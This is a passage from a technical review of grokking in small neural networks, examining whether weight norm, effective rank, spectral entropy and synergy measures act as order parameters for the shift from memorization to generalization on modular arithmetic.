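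To test this, they trained networks on the full table and then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, the networks lost their ability to generalize, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. Final test accuracy fell from near-perfect to near zero over a narrow range of sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. This is good evidence for separating phase from timing, because the amount of data determined whether the networks still generalized, and the strength of weight decay made no visible difference.

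Timing can still distort estimates of the critical amount of training data. *Omnigrok* puts it at about 25% of the table for P = 113. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 12–16% of the same table, and some generalized fully, many of them after millions of epochs at middling accuracy. *Omnigrok*'s higher estimate probably reflects shorter training.

Varma and colleagues admit that their explanation is incomplete, because networks can also grok without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent is also biased toward efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay is.

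Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, find some support for both accounts. They trained transformers on 20% of the table for addition modulo 117, letting the norm vary in some and periodically rescaling the weights in others to keep it roughly constant. The rescaled networks generalized quickly and consistently, so generalization does not require a falling norm. The others needed strong weight decay to do the same. They attribute the result to the effective learning rate, which for optimizers like Adam is roughly the learning rate divided by the norm. A step of a given size changes the direction of a weight vector less when its norm is large, which slows the learning of new features.

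Adding layer normalization, which brings the network's internal activations to a standard size, reversed the result, and the rescaled networks failed to generalize. Their attention layers received inputs so large that the attention patterns became hard to train, and because the norm was fixed, the networks could not shrink the weights responsible. In this setting, a smaller norm in one part of the network did help, much as *Omnigrok* would suggest.

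### A delay law

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* tests cause and effect by holding the norm at different values. Its main network has two layers, no attention and no layer normalization, and learns addition modulo 59 from 40% of the table. Without intervention, this network reaches 90% test accuracy when its norm is about 54.5. The intervention multiplies all the weights by a common factor after each step to hold the norm at ρ times this value.

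| ρ | Norm held at | Median steps to 90% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

The networks generalized at every one of these norms, but took much longer at the higher ones. A finer sweep from ρ = 0.85 to 1.25 gave

T ∝ e^(αρ), with α ≈ 7.6,

so each additional 10% of norm roughly doubles the time. No network at ρ = 1.30 generalized within 20,000 steps, which had led the research group to conclude in an earlier report that a high norm prevents grokking. With 30,000 steps, most of them did generalize.

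The exponent was about 7.5 for four moduli from 41 to 71. A transformer without layer normalization followed the same kind of law, with an exponent of about 15. Rescaling the weights once, without holding the norm there afterward, had little effect because the norm soon returned to its usual course. With layer normalization, holding any one group of weights at a higher norm delayed generalization by at most a factor of about two.

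These experiments also show that the effective learning rate can't explain the delay in this network. Networks at ρ = 1.30 with a learning rate of 0.008 had an effective learning rate about five times that of networks at ρ = 0.85 with a learning rate of 0.001, but took 11 times as long.

The norm can also be used as a practical control. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) added a training objective that organizes the network's representation but also inflates its norm. With the norm held at 45, all ten runs generalized, at a median of 8.6 times the normal speed.

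### Is there a norm at which the delay becomes infinite?

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* contrasts its law with double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows or trains for longer. It describes double descent in a linear model as a saddle-node bifurcation, where a stable and an unstable state merge and disappear. Near the bifurcation point, the transition time grows as one over the square root of the distance to that point. The paper supports the contrast only by argument, as it did not measure double descent in its own networks.

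A follow-up by the same first author, Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, fitted the saddle-node formula to grokking times directly:

T ∝ (w₀ − ‖W‖)^(−1/2).

The choice matters because this formula becomes infinite at w₀. A network held at or above that norm would never generalize, so the norm would control the phase as well as the timing. The exponential stays finite at every norm, and it fitted better at all five moduli, though only marginally at P = 43. But the norms covered a narrow range, from 46 to 62 at P = 59, and a curve that becomes infinite at a larger norm could look exponential over that range.

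One of Truong's checks leaves this question open. The runs at ρ = 1.25 generalized after about 25,000 steps in 32-bit arithmetic, in which very large logits cause rounding errors. When Truong repeated them in 64-bit arithmetic, they did not generalize within 60,000 steps, although the exponential predicts roughly 26,000. The rounding errors apparently sped up the transition and may also have affected the earlier runs at 1.25 and 1.30, so the claim that a high norm only delays grokking is well supported up to about ρ = 1.15.

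### The norm works mainly through the size of the logits

Larger weights also produce larger logits. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient is almost zero when a network's logits are large and correct on the training pairs. Truong separated the two effects by dividing the logits by a constant, the temperature, before computing the loss. This changes the scale of the logits used in the loss without changing the weight norm.

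At P = 59, raising the held norm by 15% increased the time to 90% test accuracy from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. A temperature of 1.7 reduced it to 3,450 steps, with the norm still 15% higher. Adjusting the temperature to restore the original logit size removed 83% of the added delay at P = 59 and 89% at P = 97. With squared error, which gives the outputs a fixed target, the same increase in norm multiplied the time by only 1.7 to 1.9, and the logits hardly changed. Truong doesn't identify the cause of that remaining effect.

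Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. A network with large initial weights can fit its training data while barely changing its internal features, which they call lazy training. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant has the same effect without changing the initial weights. They could lengthen the delay or make grokking disappear by adjusting this constant alone.

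### Rescaling a ReLU layer

The norm can also change when the network's predictions do not. Take one ReLU neuron with input weight u = 2 and output weight v = 3. For an input x it contributes

v · ReLU(ux) = 3 · ReLU(2x) = 6 · ReLU(x).

Multiplying u by a positive number c and dividing v by c leaves the contribution at 6 · ReLU(x) for every x. Multiplying ReLU's input by c multiplies its output by c, which the division of v cancels.

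| c | Input weight | Output weight | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| 1.22 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 18.25 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.3 | 400.09 |

All four versions give identical logits, loss and accuracy. (If the neuron has a bias, it must be multiplied by c as well.) The sum of squares has a minimum that depends on the function the neuron computes, here 2 × 6 = 12, but it has no maximum. If a memorizing network has a smaller norm than a generalizing one, it can therefore be rescaled to match the larger norm without changing any of its answers.

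By contrast, multiplying *both* weights by c multiplies the output by c². In a two-layer network without biases, this changes the loss but not the accuracy. The clamp in the delay-law experiments rescales weights this way, so it affects the logits.

In practice, weight decay removes much of the first kind of freedom, because it favours the version with the smallest sum of squares. This helps explain why the norm looks informative in networks trained with weight decay.

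### The norm as a marker of phase

The best argument for treating the norm as an order parameter is that networks trained in similar ways generalize at similar norms. In the delay-law study, the norm at generalization varied by only 1–2% as the training fraction went from 30% to 65%. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found a spread of 14.5% across five networks of the same width and interpreted the average as a threshold. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* conjectures that networks generalize once the norm has fallen to 30–50% of its value at memorization.

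But the supposed threshold changes with the training settings. In the delay-law study, it was 63, 55 and 49 for weight decays of 0.3, 1 and 3. More importantly, networks whose norm was held constant still went from memorizing to generalizing. The same norm can therefore occur in both phases, so it doesn't identify either one. The typical value is better understood as the norm that weight decay has produced by the time the network generalizes.

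The norm doesn't have to fall in ordinary training either. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic with squared error and no weight decay, and its norm grew as it grokked. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that the norm grew continuously for addition and subtraction with Adam and no weight decay. A falling norm also doesn't guarantee generalization. In *Deep Grokking* (2024), two networks of equal depth trained on different amounts of data generalized differently, but their norms fell smoothly along largely overlapping curves. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) concludes from several such counterexamples that a falling norm is neither necessary for grokking nor a universal sign of it.

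The evidence supports the claim that the weight norm strongly influences when generalization happens, mostly by setting the size of the logits, but only for small networks without layer normalization that learn modular addition with cross-entropy loss and weight decay. The norm does not indicate whether a network has generalized. On sparse parity, holding the norm high delayed generalization no more than weak weight decay does, so the norm may affect timing differently on other tasks.

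Longer runs in 64-bit arithmetic could overturn part of this. If networks above some norm still failed to generalize as the training budget grew, the norm would control the phase as well as the timing, but that would make it a control parameter, not an order parameter. To serve as an order parameter, the norm would have to be redefined so that it ignores harmless rescaling and separates memorizing from generalizing networks at the same weight decay and training fraction. The norm needed per unit of logit, which Varma and colleagues measured, is a more promising starting point than the raw norm, although some of their memorizing networks needed less norm per logit than the generalizing ones.

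## Does the rank of weights and representations fall before or after generalization?

The rank of a network's weights is the number of independent directions they use. A lookup table needs many directions to distinguish thousands of training pairs. A network that adds with four key frequencies needs only eight, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The rank should therefore fall when a network groks, and several research groups have seen it fall. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that generalization coincides with a fall in the rank of the weights. It suggests that weight decay pushes a network that has memorized its data towards low rank, and so towards generalization.

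If low rank causes generalization, it should appear before generalization does, but two studies seem to disagree on whether it does. Mehendale and Chopra found that the rank of a transformer's weights falls fastest after test accuracy has reached 95%. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* that a transformer's activations concentrate in fewer directions before test accuracy reaches 99%.

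### Two ways to count directions

A weight matrix works like a set of separate channels. Each channel reads one direction of the input, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and writes the result along one direction of the output. The ordinary rank counts the channels whose singular value is not exactly zero, which says little about trained weights because even unused channels rarely reach zero. Effective rank counts weak channels for less. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get the shares p₁ to pₙ. Then

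effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, and a single nonzero one gives 1. Singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 have shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, which give an effective rank of 3.4. Some researchers square the singular values before calculating the shares. This lowers the 3.4 to 2.3, so effective ranks from different papers are not always comparable.

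Spectral entropy applies the same idea to activations, the numbers a layer produces when the network processes an input. The experimenter records the activations for several hundred inputs, finds the independent directions in which they vary, and calculates each direction's share of the total variance. With d directions,

spectral entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log d.

The result is 1 if the activations vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary in only one. Variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 0.875. Raising d to this power gives the effective number of directions, here 4^0.875, or about 3.4.

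The effective rank of the weights and the spectral entropy of the activations need not change together, because activations depend on the inputs as well as the weights. Suppose a layer has two channels with singular values of 3 and 1. If the inputs have three times the standard deviation along the weak channel, the outputs vary equally in both directions and the spectral entropy is 1. If they have three times the standard deviation along the strong channel instead, the spectral entropy is about 0.1. The effective rank of the weights is 1.8 in both cases. Weight decay can also lower the effective rank without changing the activations, by removing channels that carry no signal.

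### When a transformer's weights lose rank

Mehendale and Chopra trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the addition table modulo 97, with a weight decay of 1, for 25,000 steps. They defined their timing measure on 15 random seeds and tested it on 15 new ones. Of these 30 networks, 29 grokked. All of them fitted their training data within 250 steps, but the onset of generalization, at 95% test accuracy, ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. This wide range helps distinguish a fall in rank caused by memorization, which should come at about the same step in every run, from one tied to generalization, which should move with the onset.

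The effective rank of the matrix that feeds the neurons fell twice. The first fall is unrelated to grokking. Random initial weights fill all directions, and weight decay shrinks them to 2% of their original size by step 4,000, which lowers the effective rank to about 60% of its starting value. The rank then plateaued before falling again. This second fall was steepest an average of 905 steps after the onset, or 850 steps for the new seeds alone, and its steepest point came after the onset in 27 of the 29 runs. The delay had a standard deviation of 506 steps measured from the onset, compared with 4,234 measured from memorization.

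Only part of the second fall in rank follows the onset, although Mehendale and Chopra summarize it as compression following the onset. The fall began at an average test accuracy of 34%, about 1,900 steps before the onset, and was 37% complete by the onset. In 28 of the 29 runs, however, it began only after test accuracy had reached 10%. In these transformers, the rank therefore falls while accuracy rises and continues to fall afterward. If the total fall is measured from the beginning of training, which includes the decay of the initial weights, only about a third of it comes after the onset.

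Between step 4,000 and the end of training, the effective rank fell by 60% in the networks that grokked but by only 15–23% in seven that did not generalize. Six of those seven had weaker weight decay, though, which by itself leaves more of the initial weights in place.

Comparing runs at the same step and weight decay avoids this problem. At step 15,000, 21 of the runs had passed their onset and eight had not. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many channels held 99% of the total squared singular values. The average was 22 in the runs that had generalized and 67 in those that had not, and the one run that never generalized had 81. So in this architecture, rank distinguishes well between runs that have generalized and runs that have not.

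*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) shows how much the timing depends on architecture. Truong trained networks on addition modulo 59 and measured how much of the embedding's total fall in effective rank, counted from the start of training, was complete when test accuracy reached 90%. The share was 87% in a transformer without layer normalization, 25% in the same transformer with it, and 66% in a network without attention. The 87% figure fits Mehendale and Chopra's results, since their transformers also lacked layer normalization and had completed 78% of the embedding's fall by the onset.

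The comparison with layer normalization used few seeds, so the exact shares are uncertain. It is also unclear why normalization delays the fall. Truong suspected that it makes the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, and specified a test of this idea in advance. If the idea were right, normalizing only the size of the embedding would also delay the fall. But 90% of the fall was complete by the onset, so Truong rejected the explanation.

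Truong also measured how long the rank takes to settle after the onset. In networks without attention whose weight norm was held fixed, the median was about 18,000 steps for addition, roughly as long as the wait for generalization. This lag counts only steps after the onset, so it shows that compression continues for a long time, not that it starts late. At the onset, the embedding's effective rank in these networks was still three to five times its final value, so a measurement taken then is a poor guide to the finished network.

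### How many directions the outputs depend on

Effective rank describes the weights whether or not the network uses them. To find out how many directions the network uses, Mehendale and Chopra kept the k strongest channels of one matrix, deleted the others, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The obvious next step is to find the smallest k that preserves 99% of test accuracy.

This count can mislead because accuracy ignores the size of the margins. Suppose deleting certain channels changes the margins by up to 0.3. The model may then get a test pair with a margin of 0.1 wrong, but it will still get one with a margin of 0.5 right. If further training raises the margins from 0.1 to 0.5, accuracy no longer depends on those channels, even though deleting them changes the outputs as much as before.

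This happened in Mehendale and Chopra's second network, an MLP (a network of plain layers without attention) with one hidden layer of 128 neurons that square their input. They trained it to minimize squared error. Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, the median margin rose from 0.105 to 0.470, and the number of directions needed to preserve accuracy fell from 110 to 65, which made the network seem much simpler.

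To check this, they also counted the directions needed to keep the outputs within 10% of their original values:

‖fₖ − f‖ ≤ 0.1 ‖f‖,

where f is the list of all outputs on the test pairs and fₖ is the same list after truncation to k channels. This output count stayed at 122 throughout the same period and ended at 127. An untrained network needed 116. The MLP had therefore become more confident without coming to depend on fewer directions.

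In the transformer, the output count does fall. Three thousand steps before the onset, the four matrices examined needed 27 to 53 directions each. They needed 11 to 17 at the onset and 9 to 14 after another 3,000 steps. Mehendale and Chopra's variant of excluded loss rose at about the same time as the count fell, which fits the removal of memorized answers during cleanup. The networks that never generalized ended with two to nine times as many directions as those that did.

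The output count and the effective rank give different timings for the same matrix. For the matrix that feeds the neurons, the output count had fallen halfway about 860 steps before the onset, while the effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after it.

Weak channels may explain the difference. A matrix with ten singular values of 1 and ninety of 0.03 has an effective rank of 27. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, deleting the ninety weak channels changes the output by only 9%, so the output count is 10. The effective rank falls towards 10 only as weight decay removes the weak channels. Similarly, the transformer's outputs may have stopped depending on leftovers from memorization well before those leftovers disappeared from the weights.

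### An MLP that generalizes without losing rank

The MLP shows that generalization does not require low rank. Its first-layer weights had an effective rank of 114.6 before training and about 116 when test accuracy reached 95%, at around step 12,600. The effective rank began to fall noticeably only about 6,400 steps later, and by step 100,000 it had fallen by only about 10%. A threshold on effective rank could not have distinguished the memorizing network from the generalizing one.

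This network stays at nearly full rank because it uses nearly all the available frequencies, and each one takes up four directions since the network reads the two inputs separately. The squared-error loss adds another constraint because its target, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other 96, contains every frequency in equal strength. Leaving out one frequency changes the outputs by √(2/97), or 14%, which is more than the output count allows.

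However, the loss is only part of the reason. When Mehendale and Chopra trained the same MLP with cross-entropy, the output count was still about 120 just after the onset and fell to 70–81 only much later.

The late fall in effective rank under squared error depends on the optimizer. AdamW divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a constant, ε = 10⁻⁸. Late in training, the gradients are so small that ε dominates the divisor. AdamW then behaves like ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001/10⁻⁸, or 100,000.

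Under these conditions, the strongest channels grow. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the largest singular value roughly doubled, from 112 to 218, while the weaker half of the channels hardly changed. The weight norm also grew. The singular values became less even, so the effective rank fell even though the weaker channels remained. When Mehendale and Chopra continued training from step 20,000 with ε = 10⁻⁶, the effective rank rose to 117.8 instead, and test accuracy stayed at 100%.

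Effective rank is therefore not an order parameter for grokking in general. It distinguishes memorizing from generalizing transformers in these experiments, but in the MLP it mostly reflects how the optimizer handles very small gradients.

### Does imposing low rank speed up grokking?

To test cause and effect, Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of one matrix from the start of training. They wrote it as a product, W = AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so the rank of W can't exceed r. Splitting a matrix changes how it trains even without a limit on its rank, so they compared the rank-limited networks with a control in which the matrix was split but could still reach full rank.

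| Split matrix in the transformer | Largest possible r | Runs that grokked | Average onset in those runs (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| Weights feeding the neurons | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
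| | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| | 16 | 0 of 5 | – |
| | 8 | 0 of 5 | – |

The finished transformer needs only about 13 directions in the weights feeding the neurons and 8 in the embedding, so most of these caps are high enough to allow the solution. Even so, capping the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. A few groups of capped runs have an earlier average onset than their control, but those averages exclude every run that failed to grok.

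The MLP shows why the control matters. Splitting its first-layer matrix without limiting the rank moved the onset of grokking from about step 12,500 to step 1,700. With the rank capped at 32, the onset came at about step 4,100. The cap therefore makes grokking about two and a half times slower than in the split network without a cap, which is the proper control, even though it appears to make grokking three times faster when compared with the original network.

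Mehendale and Chopra also tried the gentler method of penalizing the sum of the MLP's singular values. The penalty lowered the effective rank before the onset to 79, compared with 116 without it, but delayed the onset from step 12,700 to step 16,200.

These experiments are good evidence that imposing low rank does not by itself speed up grokking. The count of 15 failures is less certain, because all transformer runs stopped at 25,000 steps and the embedding control needed 18,000 on average, so some failed runs might have grokked later. Chance also seems to have a large effect with only five seeds per setting, since capping the embedding's rank at 24 worked much better than capping it at 32.

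Capping rank from the first step may also do harm because a network might need more directions while it is still finding a solution than it needs once it has one. Capping rank also doesn't test whether a transformer could generalize if its rank were kept from falling.

### Activations concentrate before test accuracy reaches 99%

Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the addition table modulo 97 and measured the spectral entropy of the 128 activations just before the output layer. Entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to an average of 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99%, at around step 14,360. This corresponds to a drop in the effective number of directions from about 44 to 19.

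They report that entropy crossed 0.609 before generalization in all ten runs, by an average of 1,020 steps. This can't be literally true, because 0.609 is the average entropy at the step where test accuracy reached 99%, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Entropy declined steadily, so a run still at 0.654 at that step had not yet crossed 0.609.

The lead time of 1,020 steps uses a different definition, counting from the first measurement where entropy had fallen by more than 0.05 over the previous five measurements, or 1,000 steps. This happened before 99% test accuracy in all ten runs. Over the whole wait, entropy fell by only about 0.012 per 1,000 steps on average, so the definition requires a fall at least four times as fast. The result supports a rapid fall in entropy before 99% accuracy but not a fixed critical value.

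The supposed critical value also varies between tasks. It was 0.655 for composing permutations of five objects, where the rapid fall came before generalization in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute the other five runs to the short wait before generalization on this task, which left little time for a fall over 1,000 steps to appear.

Spectral entropy has some connection to the mechanism. In five further runs on addition, Truong and colleagues measured how closely the main directions of the activations followed waves in a + b. This alignment rose as entropy fell, with an average correlation of −0.82 before generalization. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that drift steadily in opposite directions will be strongly correlated.

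Low entropy does not guarantee generalization, though. Truong and colleagues trained an MLP on addition modulo 41, and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the values in their transformers, but test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. They conclude that a fall in entropy is necessary but not sufficient for grokking in their setting, and suggest that the MLP failed because it lacks attention's tendency to learn waves. Missing attention can't be the whole explanation, since the MLPs of Mehendale and Chopra and of Truong did generalize on modular addition. Entropy is still a poor order parameter, because it fell furthest in a network that never generalized.

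### What the mixing experiment shows

To test whether the fall in entropy causes generalization, Truong and colleagues mixed the activations of different training examples. If zᵢ is the list of activations for example i, the mixed version is

z̃ᵢ = 0.9 zᵢ + 0.1 zᵢ₊₁.

The network had to predict the answer to example i from both the original and the mixed version. All ten runs still grokked, but on average about 5,020 steps later than without mixing (p = 0.044). The p-value comes from a one-sided test for a delay. A two-sided test would give about 0.09, so this result is weak on its own.

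A larger experiment kept the mixing but rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the unmixed runs. Of 30 runs, 28 grokked, with an average delay of 8,304 steps (p = 5 × 10⁻⁵), so a change in the weight norm does not explain the delay. The two runs that failed to grok never reached the critical entropy, as Truong and colleagues would expect.

It is less clear that entropy explains the delay. Truong and colleagues say that mixing prevents the activations from concentrating, but the mixing itself does not spread them out. If the examples in a batch are in random order, the covariance matrix of the mixed activations is

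(0.9² + 0.1²) Σ = 0.82 Σ,

where Σ is the covariance of the original ones. Every variance shrinks by the same factor, so the shares and the spectral entropy stay the same. Mixing can keep entropy high only by changing the gradients and so the course of training. If it slows learning in general, it would delay both the fall in entropy and generalization, without one causing the other. Truong and colleagues accept that such side effects are possible and do not claim to have proved causation.

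They also argue that entropy carries different information from the weight norm, because the correlation between the two is only −0.248. Their 95% confidence interval, −0.049 to 0.050, does not contain that estimate. It is almost exactly the range that chance would produce if the true correlation were zero (1.96/√1,556 ≈ 0.050 for their 1,556 pooled measurements), so they probably printed it by mistake. The usual formula gives an interval from about −0.29 to −0.20, and even this is too narrow because measurements from the same run are not independent.

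### Can both timings be right?

The two studies differ in more than their results.

| | Mehendale and Chopra | Truong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Weights feeding the neurons | Activations before the output layer |
| Test accuracy that counts as generalization | 95% | 99% |
| Event they timed | Steepest fall | First rapid fall |
| Share of the table used for training | 30% | 20% |
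| Average timing | 905 steps after | 1,020 steps before |

Much of the disagreement comes from which event is reported. A fall that starts slowly and then accelerates is steepest some time after it first becomes noticeable. If Mehendale and Chopra had reported the start of the second fall instead, they too would have found that it came before generalization, by about 1,900 steps.

The accuracy threshold has an effect in the same direction, because a network reaches 99% later than 95%. Average test accuracy in their transformers was already 97% at the onset, so a 99% threshold would probably have delayed the onset by only a few hundred steps. That would shorten the 905-step lag but might not remove it.

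There may also be a real difference between weights and activations. In the transformer, the output count fell before the effective rank of the same weights fell fastest, which suggests that the network's computation narrows before its weights do. Spectral entropy describes the directions that carry signal, so it should behave more like the output count than the effective rank.

Neither study shows that these falls begin before test accuracy starts to rise. Test accuracy in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers was already about 60% when the output count was halfway down. Truong and colleagues measured their lead time back from the point where accuracy reached 99%, so their rapid fall may also have come while accuracy was rising. The slow decline in entropy starts much earlier, but weight decay acting on the initial weights can also cause slow drift.

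Measuring both quantities in the same runs could settle which falls first. Truong recorded weights and activations together in a transformer and found that both kept compressing after test accuracy reached 90%, but this does not show which began to fall first. Saving the network every 50 steps or so and finding the halfway point of each fall with the same rule would allow a better comparison. If spectral entropy consistently reached its halfway point first, the activations would be narrowing before weight decay removed the unused directions from the weights. If both reached it together, the disagreement would be due to thresholds and definitions. The experiment should also include transformers trained on shuffled answers with the same weight decay, because if the fall also occurred in those networks, it would not depend on generalization.

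## What do synergy and other information measures show?

Effective rank and spectral entropy measure how many directions a network uses, but not how its neurons share information. Information is redundant when several neurons carry copies of it, and synergistic when it can be recovered only from all of them together. Researchers have tracked grokking with synergy, the information a hidden layer holds about its inputs, and the size of the smallest file that can store the weights. Most of these measures rise and then fall, which makes them awkward order parameters.

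### Synergy, redundancy and the O-information

The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent coin flips, and let X₃ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither X₁ nor X₂ alone gives any information about X₃, but together they determine it. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) uses this kind of example to show that three variables can depend on each other even when every pair is independent. Redundancy is the opposite. If X₁, X₂ and X₃ are copies of one coin flip, any one of them determines the other two.

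Exclusive-or is addition modulo 2, and larger moduli work the same way. If a and b are random numbers modulo 97, knowing only one of them leaves all 97 sums equally likely, but knowing both determines the sum. Together the two inputs carry log₂ 97, or about 6.6, bits of information about the sum, all of it synergistic.

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, introduced the O-information to show whether redundancy or synergy dominates in a group of n variables:

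Ω = (n − 2) H(X₁, …, Xₙ) + Σⱼ [H(Xⱼ) − H(X₋ⱼ)].

H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a variable or group of variables, and X₋ⱼ stands for all the variables except Xⱼ. Redundancy dominates when Ω is positive, and synergy dominates when it is negative. Ω is always zero for two variables.

| Variables | (n − 2) × joint entropy | Sum over j | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent bits | 3 | −3 | 0 |
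| Exclusive-or | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Three copies of one bit | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| An exclusive-or triple and an unrelated triple of copies | 12 | −12 | 0 |

The last row shows that Ω gives only the net balance, so a value of zero can mean either that the variables are unrelated or that synergy and redundancy cancel.

Partial information decomposition measures redundancy and synergy separately. It splits the information that two sources hold about a target into a redundant part, a synergistic part and a unique part for each source (Riedl and Rosas, 2026, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*). Mutual information supplies only three equations for these four unknowns, so researchers have to choose a definition of redundancy, and no definition suits every case. With six or more sources, the full decomposition also becomes too large to compute. The O-information avoids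 both problems but measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy.

### Synergy in a network that groks

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, applied the O-information to modular addition. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 250 neurons on 40% of the table for P = 97, using five random seeds. To measure synergy and redundancy, they:

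1. clustered the neurons into 10 groups;
2. estimated the entropies with a Gaussian copula, which assumes that the variables depend on each other in the way jointly normal variables do;
3. searched every subset of the groups for synergy and redundancy.

Clustering the 250 neurons into 10 groups makes the search possible because the groups have only 968 subsets with three or more members. The individual neurons form over 2.5 million triples alone, and many more larger subsets.

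At a weight decay of 0.1 (given as 0.01 elsewhere in the paper), Clauw and colleagues distinguish five phases, which they call feature learning, emergence, divergence, delayed emergence and decoupling. "Emergence" refers to synergy, the joint behaviour of the neurons. Synergy peaks early in training and falls as test accuracy rises. Clauw and colleagues also trained networks with a weight decay of 2.0, and conclude that both weight decay and the initial weights can strengthen the emergent phase.

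They propose using the early peak to predict whether a network will grok. Five seeds are too few to establish how often that prediction would be wrong. An early signal can also appear in networks that never grok, as Mehendale and Chopra's Fourier alarm did.

Clauw and colleagues define a progress measure as a metric causally related to the loss, so a measure that only correlates with grokking does not meet their definition. They looked for causal evidence by retraining sub-networks, and they call the results preliminary. Retraining changes the weights, so it can show that a set of neurons is able to learn the task, but not that synergy among those neurons made the original network generalize.

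Removing neurons without retraining is a more direct test, and language models provide some evidence of this kind. Riedl and Rosas describe work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who ranked attention heads by how synergistic they were with other heads. Removing the synergistic heads hurt performance on complex tasks more than removing the redundant ones did. Randomly initialized networks had no such core of synergistic heads, so training must have created it. These results support a causal role for synergy in those models but don't show whether it has one in grokking.

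### Multiplication is invisible to a Gaussian copula

The Gaussian copula limits the kinds of synergy the method can detect. The method replaces each value of a variable with its rank, maps the ranks onto a normal distribution, and calculates all the entropies from the correlations between pairs of variables. In exclusive-or, every pair is uncorrelated, so the method estimates 0 when the true value is −1.

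The same problem affects the waves that networks use for modular addition. Fourier multiplication depends on products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). The two cosines completely determine their product, but the product is almost uncorrelated with either of them, so a Gaussian copula finds almost no dependence among the three.

A Gaussian copula does detect synergy when variables add up. If X₁, X₂ and independent noise are normal with variance 1, and X₃ is the sum of all three, then Ω is −0.21 bits. The synergy that Clauw and colleagues measured is probably closer to this additive kind. It could still track grokking, but it does not directly measure the network's ability to combine a and b.

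Clustering hides some synergy too. The groups contain 25 neurons on average, and the method measures only dependence between groups. If 20 neurons in one group jointly encoded something, the O-information of the groups would not show it.

### Is it an "emergent phase transition"?

Synergy is a poor order parameter because it rises and then falls, so a low value could come from a network that hasn't started building a solution or from one that has finished.

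Some quantities in physics, such as the magnetic susceptibility of iron, have this shape. Susceptibility measures how strongly the iron's magnetization responds to a small change in the external field. It is low when the iron is very hot or very cold, and it peaks at the Curie temperature. Such a peak helps locate a phase boundary, but it does not show which side a sample is on. Synergy may be a similar quantity for grokking.

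Testing whether the synergy peak behaves like a susceptibility peak would require a different experiment. Susceptibility peaks as physicists vary the temperature, and the peak becomes taller as the sample grows. Clauw and colleagues plot synergy against training time and do not vary the size of the task or network. They also normalize their curves, so a peak of 0.01 bits could look as large as a peak of 5 bits. Bi and colleagues, who vary the size of the task in their study, list Clauw and colleagues' paper among those that interpret grokking as a transition. Clauw and colleagues' data support a weaker description, in which synergy peaks during training and declines as the network generalizes.

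Riedl and Rosas call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about a task-relevant outcome. The O-information treats all its variables alike and has no designated outcome, so it can detect synergy among neurons that has nothing to do with the correct answer. Synergy by this measure is therefore not enough to call a network's behaviour emergent by Riedl and Rosas's definition.

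Two years after the original paper, Riedl and Rosas still list the link between grokking and synergy as a conjecture. They expect redundancy to dominate during memorization and synergy to take over abruptly when the network generalizes. They reason that redundant and unique information gives the optimizer an immediate gradient, while synergistic information is useless until several weights are coordinated. They also predict that a regularizer that suppresses joint dependence would delay or prevent generalization without affecting memorization.

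They say the results of Clauw and colleagues partly support this conjecture. That seems to overstate the support, since synergy was falling as test accuracy rose. The results and the conjecture could be compatible if synergy builds up before generalization and weight decay then removes some of it, but that is a different prediction from an abrupt shift to synergy at the jump.

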